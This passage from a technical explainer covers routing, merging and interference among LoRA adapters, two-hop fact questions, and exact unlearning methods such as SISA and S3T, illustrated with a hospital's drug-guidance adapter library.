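| LAG, second stage | 6 | 5 |

The choice changes twice, although the adapters and the activation stay the same.

To measure how often the routers chose correctly, Fleshman and Van Durme trained adapters on nine datasets and checked whether the right one was among the four that each router selected for a token. Choosing at random would succeed 44% of the time. Across four models, Arrow averaged 48% to 50% and SpectR 52% to 55%. Many tokens could come from any of the datasets, so perfect accuracy isn't a fair target. SpectR reached 70% to 75% on the most distinctive dataset but fell as low as 27%, well below chance, on a paraphrase dataset that resembled several others. The answers were still good, because the adapters it chose instead had learned similar tasks. Arrow also became less accurate as the adapters'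 rank grew, because the single direction it uses to represent each adapter then describes less of what the adapter does.

### Choosing once for the whole question

*LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) chooses the adapters once per question instead of separately for each token, and it doesn't train a router. It runs the question through the model with every adapter attached and records each adapter's output vector at the last token in the final transformer block. It scores each adapter by either the length of this vector or the inverse of its entropy, which is higher when the output is concentrated in a few numbers. The model then answers with the 20 highest-scoring adapters, mixed in proportion to their scores.

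With 260 task adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score on eight reasoning tasks from 27.3 to 38.3 using length and to 40.0 using entropy. A method that compared each question with the adapters' training texts and averaged the closest adapters scored 42.5, so a developer who has those texts would do better to use them on these tasks.

Scoring by output size can also mislead, because an adapter's output may be large only because training changed its weights more. If adapter 2 in the example had weights twice as large, its LAG score would rise from 5 to 10 and it would be chosen, although the question would be no more relevant to it. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compares directions instead. It passes 20 examples from each adapter's training data through the base model, averages the activations, applies the adapter's $BA$, and stores the direction of the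 result. For a new question, it chooses the adapters whose outputs point closest to their stored directions.

On 48 tasks with Llama-2-7B, this method averaged 50.2, compared with 36.9 when the same outputs were scored by size. SpectR averaged 48.2, the two versions of LoRA on the Go averaged 44.1 and 46.0, and using the adapter trained for each task averaged 58.2. D Souza and colleagues warn that a stored direction may reveal something about the data behind it. A hospital that deletes an adapter should therefore erase its stored direction too.

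Other developers train the router and the adapters together. In 2026, Xu, Ke and colleagues, in *Optimizing LoRA Allocation of MoE with the Alignment of Topic Correlation*, presented TopicLoRA, which guides this training with a list of broad topics, such as scientific and technical knowledge. A text encoder estimates how closely each question relates to each topic, giving a distribution $P_{\text{prior}}$. The router produces its own distribution $P_{\text{post}}$ over the adapters, and training minimises

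$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{post}} \,\|\, P_{\text{prior}})$$

The second term penalises the router for departing from the topics. TopicLoRA improved accuracy by 2.4% on average over earlier methods. All its adapters share one matrix $A$, and every adapter contributes to every answer, with a weight that depends on the question. A topic's knowledge is therefore not confined to one removable file, and deleting an adapter would leave whatever the shared matrix and the other adapters had learned from that adapter's topic.

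### How well routing works for facts

Back and colleagues measured how much a library could gain with *oracle routing*, where the experimenter always loads the correct adapter. They divided the 64,000-token phone book on which a single rank-32 adapter had struggled into eight parts of 8,000 tokens, and gave each part its own rank-4 adapter. The eight small adapters stayed accurate, although together they had the same number of parameters as the large one.

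This supports dividing the data, although it may not show that small adapters store facts more efficiently. If each of the eight small adapters was trained for as many steps as the large one, together they received eight times as much training, and each phone number came up more often.

Separate adapters lost their advantage when a practical router chose between them. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 15 machine-learning papers and chose between them by comparing embeddings of the question and the papers. The library scored well below what it achieved with oracle routing, which always picks the right adapter, and even below a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. An adapter for the wrong paper did worse than the shared adapter, whose training had at least included the right paper.

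They then compared the embedding router with Arrow, SpectR and LAG on longer documents, which they split into chunks with one adapter per chunk. They tested Qwen3-8B on NarrativeQA, which measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY, the multiple-choice test. The table also gives results for merging the three highest-scoring adapters, a hedge against choosing the wrong one.

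| Method | NarrativeQA, one adapter | NarrativeQA, three merged | QuALITY, one adapter | QuALITY, three merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 21.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| SpectR | 19.4 | 21.3 | 35.6 | 42.1 |
| LAG | 18.3 | 21.3 | 36.3 | 41.7 |
| Embedding | 19.1 | 21.2 | 37.8 | 42.4 |
| Single adapter, no router | 25.8 | – | 42.4 | – |
| No adapter | 16.4 | – | 32.0 | – |

No router beat the single adapter on either test. When Arrow chose one adapter on QuALITY, the model scored less than two points higher than with no adapter. SpectR and LAG did better than Arrow on QuALITY but worse on NarrativeQA, so refining the routing score brought no consistent gain.

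Routing errors explain only part of the gap. Some questions, especially in NarrativeQA, need evidence from several chunks, so dividing the chunks among adapters leaves no single adapter with the full answer. The hospital should therefore keep a drug's maximum dose in the same adapter as the exceptions for patients with kidney disease, even if they come from different chapters.

LAG did better in its own evaluation, which used 1,000 adapters, each trained on one Wikipedia article. A second set of adapters taught the model tasks such as fact checking and question answering, and LAG chose one adapter from each set. On average, LAG reached 92.1% of the score achieved by oracle routing, compared with 84.8% for Arrow and 59.5% for the model without adapters.

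Most of that gain seems to have come from the task adapters. When Fleshman and Van Durme chose the article adapter by keyword search and loaded no task adapter, the average was only 62.6%. When LAG chose the task adapter, the average was almost the same whether LAG or keyword search chose the article adapter.

The question-answering results, which are the most relevant to the hospital, were weaker. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the correct adapters raised the share of exactly right answers from 27.0% to 38.8%. LAG achieved a third of that gain, reaching 30.9%, while Arrow lowered the share to 26.1%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, even the correct adapters did not raise the score above 50.8%, and LAG lowered it to 46.5%.

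### Why facts are harder to route than tasks

Routers do much better when each adapter is trained for a task. On the 256 tasks that Ostapenko and colleagues used for training, Arrow nearly matched oracle routing. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports a router that slightly beat oracle routing on 48 tasks with Llama-2-7B, scoring 101.2% of what the adapters trained for those tasks achieved. The router tested which adapter did best on up to 200 labelled examples of each task, then matched each new question to its three nearest tasks and mixed the adapters that had done best on them.

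A router can beat the oracle only if other adapters are useful too. When Dhasade and colleagues removed the tested task's adapter and examples, their method still reached 88.4%. In D Souza and colleagues' tests, the "correct" adapter scored 44.5 on questions answered from memory, while SpectR's choices scored 51.5. These adapters probably taught the model how to answer such questions using knowledge the base model already had, and several adapters could teach that equally well.

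Some facts may be in only one adapter. If only the drug guidance adapter contains the new maximum dose, for example, an adapter trained on paediatric articles cannot supply it, however similar the router rates the two. The paediatric adapter could even make the answer worse if its training has made the model less likely to answer "I don't know".

It is also harder to tell from a question where a fact is stored than which task the question poses. "Translate this sentence into German" identifies the task, but "What is the maximum dose of warfarin?" doesn't identify a publisher or an edition. Adapters trained on similar articles may respond to similar activations, which would make them hard for Arrow or SpectR to tell apart, as with the paraphrase dataset and its neighbours. Dividing the data by both publisher and topic would create many such adapters.

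The hospital can avoid this guesswork for some of its material. Perfect routing for the phone book only requires an index of which names are in which part, and the drug guidance could have a similar index of drug names. A rule would then send a question that mentions warfarin and asks about a dose to the drug guidance adapter. The publishers' articles have no such index, so the hospital would have to test its router on questions whose source it knows and compare the results with those of a single adapter trained on everything.

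## What goes wrong when several adapters are active at once?

Even a perfect router sometimes has to load more than one adapter. If a pharmacist asks about giving a new antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, the dose may be in the drug guidance adapter and the interaction in a publisher's adapter. The library then has to merge the two, and each may work less well than it did alone. Researchers call this interference.

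Merging can fail in four ways. The combined weight change can be too large, which moves the model too far from the base model, or too small to have much effect. An adapter can respond to a question about another adapter's topic and add irrelevant output (crosstalk). Averaging can weaken a fact that only one adapter holds until it no longer determines the answer. Even if every fact survives the merge, the model may fail to combine two of them.

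### Crosstalk between two adapters

Crosstalk is easiest to see with adapters of rank 1. Such an adapter changes the weights by $v k^\top$, a column vector times a row vector, so for an activation $h$ it adds $v\,(k \cdot h)$ to the output. The vector $k$ works as a key, since the adapter adds more of $v$ the more $h$ points along $k$.

Suppose $v_1k_1^\top$ holds the maximum dose of warfarin and $v_2k_2^\top$ holds the maximum dose of ibuprofen. Both keys have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. If a question about warfarin produces exactly the activation $k_1$, the sum of the two adapters returns

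$$(v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top)\,k_1 = v_1 + c\,v_2$$

The first term is the warfarin dose and the second is crosstalk from ibuprofen. Averaging the adapters halves both terms.

| Overlap $c$ | Summed | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $v_1 + 0.1\,v_2$ | $0.5\,v_1 + 0.05\,v_2$ |
| 0.6 | $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$ | $0.5\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$ |

The ibuprofen dose is probably too weak to matter at an overlap of 0.1, but at 0.6 it is more than half as strong as the right answer. Averaging doesn't change that ratio.

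Averaging also weakens the right answer relative to the base model. Suppose the base model favours last year's warfarin dose with a strength of 0.7 on the same scale. The warfarin adapter alone favours the new dose with a strength of 1, so the model gives the new dose. Averaging reduces that strength to 0.5, so the model gives the old dose. This dilution would happen even if $c$ were zero.

Crosstalk grows with the number of adapters. If 19 other adapters each overlap with $k_1$ by 0.1 and their outputs are equally long but point in unrelated directions, their combined crosstalk is $0.1 \times \sqrt{19}$, or about 0.44 times as strong as the right answer. If all 19 outputs point the same way, the crosstalk is 1.9 times as strong as the right answer.

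The same thing happens at higher ranks. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, write the merged model's output for an activation $h_1$ from the first adapter's subject as

$$(W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)\,h_1 = (W + B_1A_1)\,h_1 + B_2A_2h_1$$

The last term is the crosstalk. It depends on the activation as well as the weights, so nobody can tell from the files alone how much the two adapters will interfere.

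### Averaging the factors adds more errors

An adapter's file stores $A$ and $B$ separately, and some merging software averages them separately too. This gives a different result from averaging the products $BA$:

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right)$$

The last two terms are cross terms, which pair one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$ and appear in neither original adapter. Averaging the products instead gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$, which has no cross terms.

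In the rank-1 example, averaging the factors gives $\tfrac{1}{4}(v_1+v_2)(k_1+k_2)^\top$, and the warfarin question returns

$$\frac{1+c}{4}\,(v_1+v_2)$$

The two doses are now equally strong, whatever the overlap. With $c = 0.1$, each has a strength of 0.275. Averaging the products instead would give 0.5 for warfarin and 0.05 for ibuprofen.

The result also depends on how each adapter is factored. Changing the signs of both $v_2$ and $k_2$ leaves the product $v_2k_2^\top$ the same, but averaging the factors then gives $\tfrac{1-c}{4}(v_1-v_2)$. With more adapters, the cross terms outnumber the useful products. For example, three adapters produce three useful products and six cross terms, each with a weight of one-ninth.

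In practice, combining the adapters' products and combining their factors can give similar results. *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) merged four ordinary LoRA adapters for Llama-3-8B both ways. Combining the products gave 57.8% on school maths problems, compared with 54.1% for combining the factors, but it did slightly worse on programming. This may be because the two methods nearly agree when all the adapters start from the same random $A$ and training changes it little, so that $A_1 \approx A_2$. But adapters with the same $A$ also respond to the same inputs, which makes crosstalk more likely.

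### Merging the three likeliest adapters

Back and colleagues tested whether merging could make up for routing errors. With their library of 15 machine-learning papers, they merged the three adapters that the embedding router ranked highest for each question. They compared five methods:

- *Linear averaging* averages the factors $A$ and $B$ separately.
- *Concatenation* joins the three adapters into one with three times the rank. Its weight change is the plain sum $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3$.
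- *Scaled concatenation* first multiplies every $A$ and $B$ by $1/\sqrt{3}$. Each product then shrinks to a third, so the result is the average of the products.
- *DARE* sets a random fraction $p$ of the weights to zero and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$ to make up for the loss.
- *TIES* removes small changes and changes that conflict with the majority.

Plain concatenation did worst by a wide margin, mainly because its weight change was too large. The change was three times as large as the average, and a rescaled version that differed only in size did about as well as linear averaging. DARE also did poorly, probably because deleting weights at random destroys some of the facts they store.

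TIES did best. It scored higher than loading only the router's first choice, and nearly as high as a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. Linear averaging came close, particularly on Qwen3-8B. TIES has three steps:

1. *Trim.* For each adapter, it keeps the largest weight changes and sets the others to zero.
2. *Elect a sign.* For each weight, it adds up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and chooses the sign with the larger total.
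3. *Merge.* It averages the changes that have the chosen sign and ignores the rest.

The table works through three weights, with trimming of any change smaller than 0.05.

| Weight | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.50 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| b | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.50 |
| c | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

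TIES prevents dilution on weight a, because a change made by only one adapter keeps its full strength. But it removes adapter 1's change to weight c, which deletes part of the answer if adapter 1 holds it. TIES also doesn't take the question into account, so it can't prevent an adapter from responding to the wrong question.

Back and colleagues measured how much merging adapters lowers the score when the router selects the right ones. They drew questions from one to five papers and used TIES to merge exactly the adapters for those papers. The score was highest with one adapter and fell with each adapter they added, even though the merged set always included the one with the answer.

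Merging is therefore worthwhile only if the router picks the wrong adapter often enough. Suppose the router's first choice is right 60% of the time and the right adapter is among its top three 90% of the time. If a wrong adapter never gives a right answer, merging the top three is more accurate than using the first choice alone only when the merged model keeps more than two-thirds of the right adapter's accuracy.

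On longer documents, whether merged adapters beat a single adapter depended on the test. With Qwen3-8B, merging three adapters raised the QuALITY score from 39.5% to 46.3%, above the 44.1% from a single adapter trained on the whole document. On NarrativeQA, where answers more often depend on several parts of the document, the single adapter beat the merged ones with all four base models.

### Damage to the base model's abilities

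Merged adapters can also make the model worse at tasks it could do without them. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four publicly available adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering maths, programming, general language tasks and medicine. They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short working programs. They included MagMax, a merging method that keeps the largest change to each weight, in their comparison.

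| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Plain sum | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| Sum at half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 |

Halving the sum recovered almost all of the loss on GSM8K and much of the loss on HumanEval, so scale was again a large part of the problem. But these tests mostly measure what the base model could already do, which shrinking the adapters to zero would fully preserve. They don't measure whether the model keeps the adapters' facts, which the hospital also needs.

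Some of the damage came from the individual adapters. Alone, the maths adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter lowered it by 5.3. The medical adapter raised it by 1.6, within the margin of error, and in a later run the programming adapter lowered it by 2.2. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost the same as the loss from merging all four. Changes in accuracy don't have to add up this way, but the match suggests that merging mainly combined the damage the adapters already did alone. Subtracting half of the maths adapter, with the other three at full strength, brought the score back up to 0.672.

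The adapters also differed greatly in size, which Aharon and colleagues measured as the square root of the sum of an adapter's squared weight changes. The maths adapter had a size of 16.6 and the others were between 1.1 and 1.7, so adding them with equal coefficients gave a mixture that was far from equal.

The first set of adapters had made merging look much worse because it included two faulty ones in place of the programming and medical adapters. Merging that set lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 for the four working adapters in a repeat run. One faulty adapter had no effect because its weight changes were so small. The other caused nearly all of the extra damage, and adding it to the four working adapters lowered the score from 0.615 to 0.381. Its makers had trained it on Llama-3, an earlier model, but its download page listed it as compatible with Llama-3.1.

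A quick test of the model's behaviour didn't reveal the fault. On ten short prompts, the model with the Llama-3 adapter chose the same next token as the base model 80% of the time, the same rate as with the working programming adapter. The Llama-3 adapter's settings file named the wrong base model, so simply comparing that name with the name of the model in use would have caught the fault.

Such mismatches are common on public sites. Aharon and colleagues searched for adapters for two base models and checked 80 of the results. Only six had the right base model and a weight change large enough to matter, although many of the others would have worked with the models they were made for. The hospital should therefore record the exact base model in every adapter's file. If it moves to a newer base model, it has to retrain the whole library.

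TIES did well in these tests but badly in others. When Zhang and Zhou merged Llama3-8B adapters for eight language-understanding tasks, TIES averaged 53.0, compared with 63.3 for a simple sum at reduced strength. When Zhang and colleagues applied TIES to $A$ and $B$ separately, the GSM8K score fell to 24.0%, compared with 57.8% when they combined the products of $A$ and $B$. Aharon and colleagues applied TIES to the full weight changes, which may explain part of the difference, because setting one number in $A$ or $B$ to zero changes a whole column or row of the product. A developer can't rely on a ranking from someone else's adapters and should compare the methods on their own library.

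### Making the adapters perpendicular

If crosstalk comes from overlapping keys, one remedy is to make the adapters orthogonal, or perpendicular, to each other. Zhang and colleagues' method, LoRI, does this by filling each adapter's $A$ with new random numbers and training only $B$. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A sparse version also leaves 90% of $B$ at zero and trains only the weights that changed most in a trial run.

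The table shows percentage scores for Llama-3-8B with one adapter for each of four tasks. The safety score is the share of harmful requests the model refused.

| Adapters | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, separate | 87.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, merged | 85.0 | 57.8 | 13.0 | 84.4 |
| LoRI, separate | 87.3 | 63.2 | 43.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, merged | 83.2 | 55.8 | 40.5 | 86.6 |
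| Sparse LoRI, merged | 81.2 | 45.2 | 34.3 | 84.7 |

Ordinary LoRA lost by far the most on programming, and LoRI nearly eliminated that loss. But LoRI lost slightly more than LoRA on maths and about twice as much on language understanding. LoRI's sparse version did worse than the full one on every task, although its adapters share even fewer weights.

Adapters with perpendicular weights can still have crosstalk. Zhang and colleagues show that the inner product of two LoRI adapters, the sum of the products of their matching weights, is close to zero. For the two rank-1 adapters, this inner product equals $(v_1 \cdot v_2)(k_1 \cdot k_2)$. It is zero whenever the outputs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular, even if the keys have a cosine of 0.6 and the warfarin question still produces $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$.

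As a remedy, Aharon and colleagues removed the part of each new adapter's output that lay in directions used by earlier adapters before adding it. This raised the GSM8K score from 0.615 to 0.635 and made no difference on HumanEval. The small gain makes sense, because the method separated only the adapters' outputs, and each adapter could still be activated by questions meant for the others.

LoRI separates the keys as well, but a real question's activation rarely lies exactly along one key. Let $k_1 = (1,0)$ and $k_2 = (0,1)$, and suppose the warfarin question produces the activation $(0.8, 0.6)$. The sum returns $0.8\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, so the crosstalk is three-quarters as strong as the right answer even though the keys are perpendicular. Random numbers in $A$ don't solve this, because they roughly preserve the angles between activations. If the base model produces similar activations for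 questions about warfarin and ibuprofen, those activations will still be similar after passing through the ibuprofen adapter's $A$.

Zhang and Zhou's method, OSRM, therefore uses data from the other tasks to choose the keys. It works as follows:

1. The program runs about 100 examples from each of the other tasks through the base model and records the activations $H$ that enter each weight matrix.
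2. It finds the directions in which these activations are weakest, by solving

$$\min_A \|AH^\top\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad AA^\top = I$$

3. It uses those directions as the starting values of the new adapter's $A$, sets $B$ to zero, and trains both as usual.

The expression $\|AH^\top\|_F^2$ adds up how strongly $A$ responds to the other tasks, and the condition $AA^\top = I$ rules out the useless solution $A = 0$. If the other task's activations all pointed along $(0.8, 0.6)$, the new key would start as $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and wouldn't respond to them. Real activations spread in every direction, so OSRM can only reduce the response. Zhang and Zhou also found that keeping $A$ fixed made the adapter much worse at its own task, so they let training adjust it, which moved it by up to 14%.

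When adapters were merged by summing them at reduced strength, OSRM raised their average score on eight language-understanding tasks from 63.3 to 72.8 on Llama3-8B and from 73.2 to 74.4 on Llama3.2-3B. It did not improve the score on Llama3-8B when the adapters were merged with TIES. Separate adapters averaged about 88 on both models, so a large part of the loss from merging remained.

Using more data could make OSRM worse. With one merging method on a smaller model, the average score was 83.3 with 100 examples per task but 78.6 with 5,000, below the 81.2 without OSRM. Zhang and Zhou suggest that related tasks share useful features, so an adapter that avoids everything the other tasks use also loses some of what it needs. Articles about warfarin and ibuprofen would share many such features.

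OSRM also makes deletion harder because each adapter's starting weights depend on activations from the other groups of documents. If a publisher leaves, its articles will have influenced even adapters that never trained on them. LoRI's random numbers don't depend on any documents, so LoRI is the better choice if the hospital has to merge adapters from different publishers.

### Why merging works better for tasks than for facts

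Merging can clearly help with tasks, as LoRA on the Go did on reasoning tests. The method, by Lee and colleagues, adds up the adapters' outputs instead of their weights, but for fixed proportions this is the same as averaging the products:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(B_iA_ih) = \Big(\sum_i w_iB_iA_i\Big)h$$

Lee and colleagues chose it because it saves the time needed to build a merged adapter for every question.

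Some of the gains seem to come from learning the required answer format. On Web of Lies, a test with yes-or-no questions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored only 5.3% without adapters. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to use that format. With 20 adapters it scored 49.3% or 51.3%, depending on how Lee and colleagues weighted them, which is no better than guessing. On another yes-or-no test, about sports, its score rose well above guessing, from 22.7% to as much as 80.0%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the same method lowered the score on counting objects from 35.3% to 27.3% or 24.0%.

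A simple decomposition explains why averaging can preserve a skill and lose a fact. Write each adapter's weight change as a part $S$ that all the adapters share and a part $U_i$ that is particular to adapter $i$. The average of $N$ adapters is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S + U_i) = S + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i U_i$$

Averaging $N$ adapters keeps the changes they share at full strength but shrinks a change found in only one adapter to $1/N$ of its strength. If all 20 adapters in a library have learned to give short answers but only one has learned the new warfarin dose, the merged model still gives short answers, but the update that teaches the new dose has only a twentieth of its original strength.

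Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, merged as many as 256 task adapters and saw a small benefit. On ten tests, Phi-3 averaged 66.6% without adapters and 67.2% with a plain average of all 256. TIES gave 66.9%, and the best of the other methods they compared gave 67.7%. The choice of what to train together mattered more than the merging formula. Grouping similar training examples and training only ten adapters raised the average to 68.9%, and their own, more complicated merging method raised that only to 69.1%.

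Averaging also treats every weight as equally important. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, compare it with training one adapter on both sets of data. Suppose adapter 1 works best when a certain weight is 1, adapter 2 works best when it is 0, and errors in this weight harm adapter 1 nine times as much. Averaging sets the weight to 0.5. Joint training on equal amounts of data would set it to

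$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 0}{9 + 1} = 0.9$$

Zangooei and colleagues used adapters that teach Qwen3-8B to judge answers against six criteria. An adapter trained to judge single answers scored 87.9 on average. Merging it with one trained to compare pairs of answers lowered the score to 86.6, even with the best mixture for each criterion, while joint training gave 90.4. The pairs came from the same material as the single answers, and the researchers expect merging to do relatively better when the two datasets are unrelated.

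Training one adapter on two publishers' articles might therefore give better answers than merging two adapters, but the hospital could no longer remove one publisher's material by deleting a file.

### Questions that need two facts

Some questions require more than one fact to answer. Suppose one adapter holds the fact that drug Y has replaced drug X, and another holds the maximum dose of Y, 40 milligrams. A pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of the drug that replaced X. This is a two-hop question, because the model has to find Y first and then its dose.

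Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Pause Recycling LoRAs*, prove for a simple model that adding two such adapters doesn't give the right answer to the two-hop question. In their analysis, the smallest weight change that corrects one fact has the same form as the rank-1 adapters above. Its key is the activation that the one-hop question produces, and its output replaces the old answer with the new one. The two-hop question partly resembles both one-hop questions, "What replaced X?" and "What is the maximum dose of Y?", so it activates both keys to some degree. The result is a mixture of "Y" and "40 milligrams", and the model never uses Y to look up the dose. Reweighting the two adapters doesn't help, because any weighted sum is still a mixture.

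The proof assumes a model with one layer and one attention head that attends equally to every word, and only the final weight matrix can change. A real language model has dozens of layers, so it might identify Y in an early layer and find the dose in a later one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out merged adapters answering two-hop questions in a real model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where each spouse lived. They then asked each model where a person's spouse lived, prompting it to reason step by step. The data included invented names and real names paired with false facts. With only these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10%. Adding a third adapter trained directly on the two-hop answers helped, especially in the larger models, but in some cases the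 router still did not use it well.

Accuracy also rose without a third adapter when both adapters were trained on extra examples about other people. The table shows results for facts about real names, with the Arrow router combining the adapters.

| Extra examples about invented people | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0–8.8% |
| Two-hop questions with answers only, in both adapters | 1.0–11.8% |
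| Two-hop questions with worked steps, in both adapters | 73.5–95.1% |
| Worked steps in the marriage adapter only | 8.8–12.7% |
| Worked steps in the residence adapter only | 10.8–35.3% |
| Worked steps for other two-hop relations, in both adapters | 43.1–92.2% |

These adapters were never trained on the two-hop answers. The worked examples taught the model to write down the spouse's name first and then find where that person lived. Once the name is in the text, the second step looks like an ordinary one-hop question, which the residence adapter can answer. The last row shows that the examples didn't have to use the same pair of relations, although a closer match worked better.

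Chen and colleagues regard this as a limitation because the developer has to know in advance what kind of reasoning users will need. They also found that merging can disrupt reasoning the base model already does well. They trained adapters on two easier versions of a set of maths problems and tested them on a harder version. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths solved 68% of the harder problems without adapters, but only 34% with the two adapters averaged and 27% with Arrow. This is probably because the model had learned to solve problems by writing code, while the adapters' training examples used only words.

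The hospital can predict some of the combinations its pharmacists will need, such as a replacement drug and its dose, or a dose and an exception for kidney disease. It could add worked examples of these to every adapter's training data. If the examples use invented drugs, no publisher's content ends up in another publisher's adapter, so the hospital can still remove a publisher by deleting one file.

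## What does deleting or retraining an adapter remove?

When the hospital deletes a publisher's adapter, or retrains a shared adapter without that publisher's articles, it discards the weights trained on those articles. This removes the articles' influence from the assistant only if they affected no other part of it. Two years before LoRA existed, Bourtoule and colleagues worked out how to arrange training to meet this condition, and later researchers applied the idea to adapters.

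### Splitting one model into many

Bourtoule and colleagues called their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and trains a complete model on each. The models share no updates. Every model answers each query, and the final answer is chosen by majority vote. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model for its shard.

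Slicing shortens the retraining. The developer divides each shard into slices, trains the model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves the weights before adding each new slice. If the withdrawn document was in the third slice, retraining can start from the weights saved after the second. For a document in a random slice, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster on average.

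With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. The loss was much smaller when all the models started from the same pretrained network, at about four points with ten shards of another image set.

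*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) froze the pretrained network and trained only a small adapter for each shard. The adapters were for image recognition and differed in design from LoRA. One graphics processor could train hundreds of them in under ten minutes. *SAFE* also let adapters learn from each other's shards. This improves accuracy, but deleting an image then requires retraining every adapter that learned from its shard. If each adapter uses five shards chosen at random, one deletion can involve retraining on about 25 shards' worth of data. *SAFE* reduced this to five by dividing the shards into groups and letting adapters learn only from shards in their own group.

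The table gives average accuracy on seven image sets, where a single undivided model scored 85.0%. All the methods in a row need about the same amount of retraining. A prototype is the average embedding of a category's images, and a developer can delete an image from it by subtraction.

| Shards | SISA | SISA with prototypes | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| 64 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
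| 256 | 63.3% | 73.8% | 77.6% |

SAFE also uses prototypes, which account for most of its lead over SISA at 256 shards. At 64 shards, nearly all of the lead comes from sharing data.

These losses are less of a worry for a library of facts. An image classifier trained on one shard has to learn the whole task from a fraction of the examples, whereas an adapter for anticoagulants only has to learn about anticoagulants. But the library needs a router to send each question to the right adapter, while SISA doesn't because it takes a majority vote across its models.

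### Switching off layers instead of retraining

Retraining an adapter takes time. Until it finishes, the hospital has to do without the adapter or keep using the one trained on the withdrawn text. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S3T, a method that avoids this delay and trains different layers of one LoRA adapter on different amounts of the data.

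Suppose several publishers share an adapter and the hospital has divided their articles into four slices. Training has four stages, which start at the top of the model and work down:

1. The program trains the LoRA weights in the top layer on slice 1. The LoRA weights in all the other layers are off.
2. It freezes the top layer's LoRA weights and trains those in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2.
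3. It freezes those too and trains the third layer's on slices 1 to 3.
4. It trains the fourth layer's on all four slices.

In a model with more layers, each stage can train a block of them.

The top layer's LoRA weights depend only on slice 1, while the fourth layer's depend on every slice. If a publisher withdraws an article in slice 3, the hospital sets the LoRA weights in the third and fourth layers to zero. This returns the adapter to exactly what it was after stage 2, before it was trained on the article. No retraining is needed, and the hospital doesn't need a saved copy of each stage because one file contains them all. The hospital does have to erase the weights, not just switch them off.

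The hospital also loses slice 4 and the rest of slice 3, and it would lose the whole adapter if an article were withdrawn from slice 1. To limit these losses, S3T trains several copies of the adapter, each with the slices in a different order, and uses the copy that keeps the most slices. The table shows what four copies retain after two withdrawals.

| Training order | Left after a withdrawal from slice 1 | Left after another from slice 2 |
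|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | nothing | nothing |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | nothing |

With five shards of 32 slices and eight orders per shard, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA before the developer had to start again. In a test with 1,000 deletions from a set of small images, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. These savings require training all the copies beforehand.

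Training in stages did little harm to general ability. After instruction training, Llama2-7B scored 43.6% on MMLU with S3T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither score measures how well the adapter recalls facts from a particular slice. A fact stored only in the top layer's LoRA weights may be harder to recall.

S3T also meets a weaker standard than exact unlearning as defined earlier. It removes every trace of the withdrawn article from the adapter, but the result matches a model trained on only some of the remaining documents. This is a reasonable stopgap for a shared adapter that gets frequent small deletion requests. The hospital doesn't need S3T when a publisher has its own adapter, because it can delete that adapter's whole file.

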